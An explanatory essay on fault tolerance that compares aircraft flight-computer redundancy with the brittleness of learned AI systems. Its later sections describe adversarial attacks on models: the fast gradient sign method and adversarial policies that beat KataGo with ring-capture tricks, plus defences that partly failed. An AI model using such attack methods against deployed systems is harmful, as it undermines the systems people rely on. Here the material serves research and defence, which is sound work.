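# Why AI Systems Break on Small Faults, and Why AI Research Rarely Builds for Resilience

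## What counts as a fault, a failure and a brittle system

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that keeps systems working after something in or around them goes wrong. It matters most where nobody can easily stop the system to repair it, as with a deep space probe or an aircraft in flight.

Most current artificial intelligence consists of learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on large bodies of example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Learned systems tolerate many disturbances. A grainy photograph usually still gets the right label, and a misspelt question usually still gets a sensible answer. Yet some small disturbances, such as one wrong number in memory or a slight change to a picture, lead to failures far out of proportion to their cause. We need precise terms to ask whether this pattern is peculiar to learned systems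 and whether it is related to the way people do AI research.

### From fault to failure

Engineers worked out most of that vocabulary before the present kind of AI existed. A joint committee on terminology began the work in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) combined the results into one scheme. In that scheme, a system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or judged cause, of an error.

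A single flipped bit shows how faults, failures and brittleness are connected. Suppose a heating controller stores its target temperature, 20 degrees, in eight binary digits as 00010100, and a cosmic ray passing through the memory chip turns one 0 into a 1. The target becomes 21 degrees if the last digit changes, but 148 if the first one does.

The fault stays dormant, with no effect on the house, until the program reads the number. The program then calculates that the room is more than a hundred degrees too cold. This wrong result is an error, and it passes through later calculations until it reaches the boiler. The boiler stays on, and at that point the controller has failed.

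Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A designer of memory chips would call the cosmic ray the fault, the changed digit the error, and the wrong number that the chip returns the failure. A programmer would call that same wrong number the fault. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a component's failure is a fault for whatever contains it or depends on it, so the chain from fault to error to failure starts again at each level.

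Many errors never cause a failure. One reason is redundancy, meaning spare or repeated components. For example, a controller with three copies of the target could let two good copies outvote a bad one. Some redundancy is accidental, and the 2004 taxonomy describes a system with none as difficult, if not impossible, to build. The other reason is how the system happens to behave. The program may overwrite the target at midnight before anything reads it, or it may be July, when no heating is needed. If the target has only moved to 21, people may disagree about whether anything failed, because the answer depends on what the controller was supposed to do and how precisely anyone specified it.

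There are many kinds of faults besides those caused by stray particles. Avižienis and colleagues classified faults by eight criteria, such as whether they are natural or human-made and whether they are malicious, and found 31 likely combinations. A programmer's bug is a development fault, a wrong server setting is an operational fault, and an outside service that does not answer is an external fault. An external fault does harm only if the system already has an internal weakness that allows it.

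That last condition helps explain how a network can mislabel a slightly odd photograph, even though the photograph is hardly a fault in the way a dead sensor is. On one reading, the network learned something a little different from what its makers intended. This difference is a development fault, which lies dormant until the right sort of input activates it. But no programmer wrote this fault, and no one can trace it to a particular line of code.

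### Silent failures and deadlines

Suppose the heating controller rejects any target above 30 degrees. It would then detect the 148, show a warning and hold the house at a default of 18, so the owner would get reduced service and know it. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signaled when the system reports it and unsignaled when it does not. Unsignaled failures are often called silent failures, but in the 2004 taxonomy a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all. In the more recent sense, a silent failure is a wrong result with no error signal. The target of 21 would cause this kind of failure because it passes the check.

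Learned systems are prone to failing silently. A conventional program that can't find a file usually stops with a message, but a neural network that receives corrupted numbers usually keeps computing and produces an output in the normal format. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or asks a human, and as a failure when it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning. The older scheme would call such reasoning an error that never reached the service, unless the reasoning was part of what the user was meant to receive. The stricter standard seems right for a system that people consult for its explanations, but its value is less clear for a spam filter.

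A system can also fail by giving a correct answer too late. A real-time requirement sets a deadline for correct output, and this rules out the simplest remedy in computing, which is to stop and start again. A payroll program can halt when something looks wrong and be restarted later, but for a program that steers a moving vehicle, the halt may itself be the failure. Its designers must decide how it will respond to a fault before the fault occurs, and they have to fit detection and recovery into the time available.

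Such demands cost money, and engineers can set them too high. The Advanced Automation System was meant to replace the ageing US air traffic control computers. Its first specification allowed three seconds of complete outage per year, and a new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes, a hundred times as much. Avižienis and colleagues give the original limit as their example of an unjustifiably high requirement, and say the project's failure wasted $1.5 billion.

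### What a network stores, and what "brittle" means

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called a weight. For each input, the network uses the weights to compute a number for every unit, called its activation. Training means showing the network many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time, so that the output moves closer to the desired one. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

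How long a fault lasts therefore depends on where it strikes. A wrong activation affects only one computation, while a wrong weight affects every answer that uses it until someone reloads the model. A wrong number during training can be worse, because the weight updates computed from it remain after the original fault has disappeared.

A system is brittle if small faults or small changes in input can cause large failures. It degrades gracefully if it loses performance roughly in proportion to the damage. Resilience requires more than graceful degradation, because the system must also keep its service acceptable during the fault and recover from it. A network that lost a tenth of its units and a tenth of its accuracy would have degraded gracefully, but it would hardly be resilient if nobody noticed the loss or restored the units. Avižienis and colleagues warn of a similar danger in fault-tolerant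 systems, where automatic masking of errors may conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of the redundancy it depends on. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, took up resilience as a framework for ubiquitous computing, in which computers are spread throughout everyday surroundings.

How brittle a system looks also depends on whether the disturbance is random or chosen to have the largest effect. For example, suppose one unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. If every input changes by 0.01, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.01 × √10,000, which is 1. If the direction of each change matches the sign of its weight, none of the changes cancel, and the sum moves by 0.01 × 10,000, which is 100. The effect is a hundred times larger even though each input changes by the same amount,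 and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows.

The second kind of change is a worst-case perturbation, a small change chosen to do the most harm. A system can pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail under a chosen change. A failure that researchers found by searching for such a change shows what an attacker could do, but not how often the system will fail in ordinary service, because faults caused by cosmic rays or loose cables are not chosen to do harm.

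### From expert systems to neural networks

In the 1980s, "brittle" was a criticism of expert systems, rivals of neural networks that stored a specialist's knowledge, in medicine for example, as hand-written rules. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named the labour required and brittleness in the face of unforeseen problems as the two major limitations in building large software. They quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had called expert systems brittle in 1983 because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

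Lenat and colleagues attributed the brittleness of expert systems to a lack of common sense. When people's specialized knowledge runs out, they wrote, people fall back on more general knowledge or on analogy. A doctor with no idea what to try next might think of the disease as an enemy in a war and look for a way to contain it. An expert system had nothing to fall back on when its rules ran out. To fix this, they planned to build CYC, a very large store of everyday knowledge, over the coming decade. They found machine learning attractive as an alternative, but decades of work had convinced them that it would not scale up without such a store.

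Others expected learning to prevent brittleness. In their 1986 book *Induction*, John Holland and his co-authors described programs that generate new rules and test the old ones as they run. They promised performance and learning "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems in AI", in a passage quoted in Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*.

Neural networks seemed to offer something similar from their construction alone. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described a toy network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four units represent the sight and four the smell, and every connection has a weight of +0.25 or −0.25. When the whole visual pattern comes in, each smell unit receives four contributions of 0.25, all pushing it the correct way, for a total of 1. If one visual unit is blanked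 out, the total drops to 0.75 but still pushes each smell unit the correct way. The same holds if some connections are missing. McClelland and colleagues concluded that such a network degrades gracefully under both damage and poor input, without anyone having to program a special recovery scheme.

The argument is sound, but it covers only lost connections. Suppose one of the sixteen weights is instead corrupted to 50 with the wrong sign. The smell unit at the end of that connection now receives 0.75 from its three intact connections and 50 in the opposite direction from the corrupted one. A missing connection takes away only its own small share, while a corrupted one can add an amount of almost any size. So the property praised by the connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with such networks, is little help in predicting what a flipped bit will do, unless something in the network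 limits how large a number can get.

In another example, McClelland and colleagues use a network that stores descriptions of the members of two gangs and retrieves a person from partial clues. They say misleading clues do no fatal harm unless the clues bring the description closer to some other person. That exception must have looked small in 1986, but a worst-case perturbation is found by deliberately searching for inputs that meet it.

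The meaning of "brittle" has also changed. The expert systems McCarthy described failed in situations their designers had not planned for, but learned systems are now called brittle also because they can fail after tiny changes well within the planned range. Pan and colleagues now list brittleness among the ordinary failures of models, next to poor calibration and invented facts. McCarthy's second complaint, that the systems did not recognise their own limitations, has barely changed, since a system with that flaw fails silently.

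### The two claims

One claim to test is that learned systems are unusually brittle. Conventional software can be brittle too, since one wrong instruction can stop a program of a million lines. A fair comparison therefore needs faults of similar size and some measure of how often each kind of system survives them. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, meaning the miles, hours of work or calls to other software over which the failures occurred. Without exposure, a count of incidents can't be converted into a failure rate. They also argue that average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, measures capability rather than reliability. In their view, a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence from those conditions.

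The other claim is about why AI systems are brittle. Researchers who train a model seldom face deadlines measured in milliseconds. They can restart a run that crashes, and they report scores from clean test data. Their systems are research-grade, which means they work well enough to produce a result while their makers watch over them, but are not required to keep serving people who depend on them. According to this claim, these working conditions do not penalise brittle designs, which then go into products with their weaknesses intact.

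There are at least two plausible explanations besides research conditions. Robustness may be hard to achieve, in which case well-funded attempts should fall short or substantially reduce accuracy or speed. Or people may sensibly pay for protection only where faults are expensive, in which case protection should appear soon after faults start to cost somebody money. The case for blaming research conditions is strongest where people already depend on a service that still lacks a known, affordable protection.

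## Aircraft flight computers: engineering that expects parts to fail

Airliner designers assume that some parts will fail in mid-air, where a restart isn't a solution. This matters most in fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers turn the pilot's control movements into electrical commands for the actuators that move the rudder, elevators and ailerons. If all the computers stop and there is no backup, the pilot can't steer.

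Hecht's *Safety of Fly-by-Wire Systems* quotes the US rule that any failure preventing continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". In practice, this means less than one such failure per billion flight hours, the figure Curtiss-Wright's *Overcoming the DO 254 DAL A Challenge* (2023) gives for flight control computers. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 250 years to fly a billion hours. No single computer is nearly that reliable, so all practical systems use redundancy.

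The Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the computers must not send erroneous signals and must remain available. These requirements conflict, because a computer that shut itself down whenever it detected a possible fault would rarely send a wrong command but would often be unavailable to the pilot.

### Majority voting

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published an analysis of how a machine could work reliably even though its parts sometimes fail. One of his building blocks was a "majority organ", which takes three inputs and passes on the value that at least two share. Engineers apply the same idea to whole computers by running three, comparing their outputs and following the majority.

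Suppose each computer gives the right answer with probability r, and suppose the failures are independent, so that one computer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The vote comes out right if all three computers are right, which has probability r³, or if exactly two are right, which can happen in three ways, each with probability r²(1 − r). The reliability of the voted system is therefore

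R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

If each computer fails with probability 0.001, the voted system fails about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single computer. But voting only helps when each computer is more likely to work than to fail. At r = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, and at r = 0.4 it gives 0.352, because the majority is usually wrong.

The voter can fail too. If it gave the wrong result once in 10,000 decisions, the system would fail about 103 times in a million instead of 3, so builders usually replicate the voter as well.

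Whether a system needs three computers depends on what it can do when it detects a fault. If two computers disagree, something is wrong, but the system can't tell which one is at fault. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two systems for which detecting a disagreement was enough. In the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the system, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red, and trains could wait. Primary flight controls need at least three computers because they have to keep working after a fault.

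### The Boeing 777

The 777 was Boeing's first airliner with fly-by-wire primary controls. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes the central idea as triple redundancy for all hardware resources, including computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. If three computers shared one power supply, a failure of that supply would stop all three.

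Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains how a pilot's command travels through the system. Sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the controls. Four electronic units digitize the measurements and send them over three data buses to the three primary flight computers. The computers calculate where each control surface should go and send commands back to the four units, which drive the actuators.

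Each of the three flight computers contains three "lanes" that do the same calculations at the same time, so the aircraft computes every command nine times. One lane in each computer, the master, transmits the commands. If a lane produces a wrong output, the other two mark it as failed. Each computer also compares its own command for an actuator with those from the other two computers and sends on the middle value. Because each computer makes this selection itself, there is no central voter that could fail.

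The middle value works better than an average when one number is badly wrong. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet above the ground and its three radio altimeters read 198, 201 and 500. The middle value is 201, while the average is about 300, an error that could be disastrous during landing. If one altimeter has already failed and the remaining two disagree by more than a set amount, the 777's computers discard both readings and continue without them.

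*A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) explains why choosing the middle value works. If one of three units is faulty, the middle value either comes from a good unit or lies between two good values, and is acceptable in both cases. Butler also notes that this method hides a fault without showing which unit is faulty, so designers add thresholds for how far a unit may stray before the others reject it. Designers find suitable thresholds largely by trial and error, and a dead unit whose output stays between two good ones may go unnoticed for a long time.

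Hidden faults are dangerous because they use up spares. Avižienis and colleagues saw the same danger in masking errors automatically. Boeing dealt with it by reporting failed lanes to the mechanics and limiting how long the aircraft could fly with them. Flight International reported that the 777 could operate indefinitely with one of its nine lanes failed. Bartley gives limits of ten days with two failed lanes in different computers and one day with a whole computer out. The spare lanes also benefit airlines commercially by letting them postpone a repair until the aircraft reaches a convenient airport.

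If more equipment fails, the controls lose functions in a planned order. In normal mode the computers provide every function, including protection against stalls and steep banking. Some combinations of failures, such as the loss of all airspeed data, put the system into secondary mode, which lacks these protections but still lets the pilots fly for a long time. In direct mode the electronic units take their commands straight from the pilot's controls instead of from the flight computers. The system enters direct mode automatically if all three computers fail, and the pilots can also select it with a switch. One pair of spoilers and a backup control for the tail's horizontal stabiliser work mechanically, through cables or levers, and don't need the computers.

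The 777 degrades gracefully because engineers worked out each reduced mode in advance and chose which functions to give up. McClelland and colleagues' toy network degraded gracefully without anyone having to program a recovery scheme.

### Where the discipline failed

Bartley states that any critical input on the 777 that must survive a first failure needs at least three sources. Boeing was less cautious with the later 737 MAX. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

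Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it quickly. The crew was therefore the backup, and had to respond within seconds while many alarms were going off. In the redesign, the computers compare both sensors and keep MCAS off if the readings disagree. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

The 737 MAX weakens the claim that demanding conditions produce resilient systems. Boeing worked under strict rules and deadlines, the remedy was cheap, and the company had used better practice on the 777 more than twenty years earlier. Demanding conditions seem to help only if someone also recognises that a particular function is critical.

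Having three sources doesn't guarantee safety either, because the logic that decides when to use each one can contain mistakes. In October 2008 an Airbus with three air-data units twice pitched nose-down in cruise without any command from the crew. The pilots recovered within seconds, after losing at most 650 feet. In an early statement reproduced in Cousot (2009), the Australian investigators said the likely origin was a single unit that was producing random spikes. They later found a weakness in the way the flight computers filtered out spikes. Similarly, Butler reports that most of the problems in flight tests of an experimental F-16 came from defects in the logic that managed the redundancy.

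### When the copies fail together

The voting formula holds only if the computers fail independently. Suppose again that each computer fails with probability 0.001, but that 10% of those failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as lightning or a shared design error. Engineers call these common-cause failures. They disable all three computers 100 times in a million, while independent failures make the vote fail only about 2 times in a million. The system still fails about a tenth as often as one computer, but more than thirty times as often as the formula gives, and adding a fourth or fifth copy would hardly help.

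Separate power supplies, electrical isolation and physical distance between the copies remove many of the causes that could make them all fail together. A design mistake is harder to guard against because every copy contains it. Engineers try to solve this through design diversity, which means making the copies different. Flight International reports that each 777 flight computer contains three different sets of microprocessors, so an error in one type of chip should affect only one lane. Bartley calls the lanes identical, but he may mean that they perform the same calculations, not that they use the same chips.

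Butler doubts that using different chips is worth much. He knew of no safety-critical system lost to a hardware design error, whereas software errors had caused numerous losses. Using different chips also makes redundancy harder to manage, which can introduce a new single point of failure. But his argument relies on a record of few hardware errors. The makers of a system that must fail less than once in a billion hours may reasonably want protection against a kind of failure nobody has seen yet.

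The corresponding idea for software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. Its supporters hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes. Some argued that each program could then be less reliable, and therefore cheaper, than a program running alone would have to be.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of this hope. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases.

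Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, the statistics in the paper imply that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. But this happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level.

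Each common fault in the analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching was probably not the cause. The faults came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other programs.

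The published counts also allow an estimate of how much voting would have helped. Suppose three of the 27 programs are picked at random and the vote counts as lost whenever at least two of them fail. On average, the trio would fail about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, so voting would cut failures nearly twentyfold. If the programs failed independently, the trio would fail about once in a million, a cut of several hundredfold.

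For this reason, Butler's verdict that the experiment "discredited" diversity at the code level seems a little strong. Knight and Leveson said their result did not mean that N-version programming never works, and that it might not extend to other programs. They did rule out, at least for this problem, multiplying the failure rates of separate programs to claim a very low combined rate. Butler reports more expert support for diversity at a higher level, where the backup uses a completely different function or approach. N-version programming may also get another trial, since Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce and that people have begun to experiment with them.

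### What testing can't show

Butler and Finelli show in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that measuring the failure rate of a whole life-critical system by testing it would take too long. Testing is therefore no substitute if nobody can calculate the reliability of the software from its parts. Take a system that should fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

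Testing still takes too long if engineers fix bugs along the way. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as testers removed bugs, and extended the trend. The program would meet the target after testers had removed 23 bugs, but waiting for the last one to appear would take around 340,000 years. Simulating flights faster than real time helps in principle, but flight control programs process ten or more inputs a second, and someone or something has to check that every output is correct.

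If the programs failed independently, a much shorter test would be enough, because testers could measure each program's failure rate separately. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is a probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. If the failures are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

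Testing can't show that the failures are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a team could test the programs together for a hundred years, probably see no joint failures, and conclude that the failures were independent. Its estimate of the system's failure rate would be several hundred times too low.

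Their argument applies only to testing. It shows that running flight software can demonstrate only part of the required reliability, but it doesn't prove that the software is unsafe. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Confidence in flight software therefore rests largely on other evidence: a precise specification, design reviews, mathematical proofs for critical parts, and records of where each piece of code came from.

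### Why learned components are hard to certify

Neural networks mostly lack that other evidence. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's main standard for software, developers are expected to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and the code back to a requirement. But if a network's job is to find the runway in a camera image, nobody can write down in full which combinations of pixels show a runway, which is the reason for using a network. Developers instead train it on labelled pictures, which produces millions of weights. An inspector can read every weight without finding one that corresponds to a requirement such as "ignore wet taxiways".

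*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts safety cases for AI with those used in aerospace and nuclear engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In those older fields, engineers start from a precise specification and break the system down into components whose behaviour they understand. Developers of modern AI systems discover much of what a system can do only after training it, and often have no agreed correct answers to measure it against. An outside supplier may also change the underlying model without telling the system's owner.

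Not all of this applies to a network in an aircraft, because its makers can freeze the weights, and a frozen network can return the same output for the same input every time. But the gaps in specification and traceability remain, so more of the evidence has to come from testing, where Butler and Finelli's limits apply. If the runway network makes no mistakes on a million test images, its makers can claim with 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule, that it errs on fewer than about 3 images in a million. At ten images a second, that still allows about one error every nine hours.

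One wrong image needn't cause an accident. The aircraft could require several images in a row to agree, although errors on successive images of the same wet runway are hardly independent. Several networks could also vote, but if they learned from the same pictures, they may get the same scenes wrong, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did with the same geometry.

A more promising approach is to limit the damage the network can do. Butler describes the Space Shuttle's fifth computer, a simple backup that was dissimilar to the four primary ones and could bring the crew home. Engineers could similarly back up a network with a conventional program, which they could certify in the traditional way. Deciding when to switch is difficult. The backup must take over from a faulty primary system in time but not from a healthy one, and a network that fails silently gives no signal to switch.

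Regulators have started with the easier cases. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on a joint process standard for learned components in aviation. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that distinguished systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency released its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025, but the proposal was not yet binding at the start of 2026.

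## Small changes to the input: image classifiers, Go programs and robots

Even if the runway network has made no mistakes on a million test images, it may fail on a copy of one of them in which every pixel is brighter or darker by too little for a person to notice. Researchers call an input an adversarial example when somebody has deliberately altered it slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Every calculation in the network still runs as designed. By 2014 researchers knew that the same altered picture often misled several networks, even ones that had different designs and had learned from different pictures.

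### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that small input changes fool deep networks mainly because the networks behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Early explanations had blamed the complicated, highly curved functions that deep networks compute.

The argument is a general form of the earlier example of a unit with 10,000 inputs, where changes aligned with the signs of the weights moved the sum a hundred times as far as random ones. If an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε, the aligned changes move the sum by

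ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, and each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by 2/255, which is two steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Aligned changes, which all push the sum in the same direction, move it by 2/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 12. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so 150,528 is replaced by its square root, 388, and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. If the sum is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, the aligned changes turn even odds into more than 100,000 to 1, while the random changes typically shift the odds by about 3%.

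For small changes to a given picture, an attacker can treat a deep network as a single sum, although the full network is more complicated. The gradient measures how fast the network's training error would grow if each pixel's value rose. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases that error. They tested it on a network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits, using changes that were visible but left the digits easy for people to read. The network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so these were silent failures. Adding random noise of the same size to the training pictures barely helped, and the error rate was still 86.2%.

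Many networks compute a function made of a huge number of flat pieces, and the linear account assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes measurements that rule out this literal version of the account. The picture and its copy lay on different pieces, and the path towards an adversarial example crossed more boundaries between pieces than a random path did. The many small pushes could still add up if they mostly kept their direction from one piece to the next, and the success of such a crude one-step attack suggests that they often do. But the way the pushes add up can't explain why training produces weights that leave a network so vulnerable.

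### Fragile patterns that predict the right answer

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training images. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so the network learns to use any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people can't see.

They defined this precisely for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number computed from a picture x. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, because small changes can make its sign match the wrong label.

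To test whether networks rely on such features, the team took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They might alter a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this collection classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

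A stricter version gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so whatever a person would recognise in a picture pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. This would be very hard to explain if the alterations were meaningless, so they must have contained something also found in pictures of real cats.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the pictures to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. Since only the pictures had changed, this suggests that the linear design of networks is not the only cause of their vulnerability to small changes.

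Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some adversarial examples have other causes, and later work has narrowed their claim further. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should count as useful features, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights.

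The distinction matters if several networks vote on what a picture shows. A second network may well not share a weakness specific to the first, but if both have learned the same fragile features, one altered picture can fool both.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer alters the current examples to make the network's error as large as possible within the limit ε, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, this cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

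If fragile features help to predict labels, a network that learns to ignore them should lose some accuracy. Suppose a picture contains one strong cue, such as the shape of an animal's ears, that gives the right label 90% of the time. It also contains 10,000 faint, independent cues, each right 51.5% of the time. A majority vote of the faint cues is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change every pixel a little can make most of the faint cues point to the wrong label, while barely changing the ears. A classifier built to withstand the attacker must rely on the ears, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures drops to 90%.

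Ilyas and colleagues derived a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in one simple mathematical setting, but they also described similar data for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a fragile classifier for such data, because fragile and robust classifiers score equally well on unaltered examples. On handwritten digits, adversarial training even slightly lowered the error rate on unaltered images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A network's brittleness may therefore have made it more accurate, or may only reflect that nobody trained it to be robust.

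### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, enclose territory, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and played far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Each step of the search is called a "visit", and KataGo plays better with more visits per move.

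In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. When it searched for a move, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and trained against steadily stronger versions of KataGo.

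The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that blocked such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training had used. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost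 the ring.

The adversary is weak at Go and loses to amateurs, but people could copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. The expert also won after giving the program a head start of nine stones.

KataGo's rating measures its play against its usual opponents, and during training it mostly played itself. Two copies of a program with the same blind spot are unlikely to create the positions that would expose it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently didn't reach one. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and analysing with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the blind spot.

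### Three defences and how they failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary soon won almost no games against the new networks, but after further training it won 47% of its games against one of them at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions, which by then had grown to a few tenths of a percent of its games. The second was nine rounds in which the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual type of network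 combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained to beat each defence.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
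| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits almost always failed at 4,096, and after nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had already faced. But an attacker could find a new variant with a fraction of the defender's computing, less than 5% for the newly trained attack in the table. The variants differed in details that people hardly notice, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People can easily teach a novice how to respond to all of them, but KataGo did not learn a general rule from its many examples.

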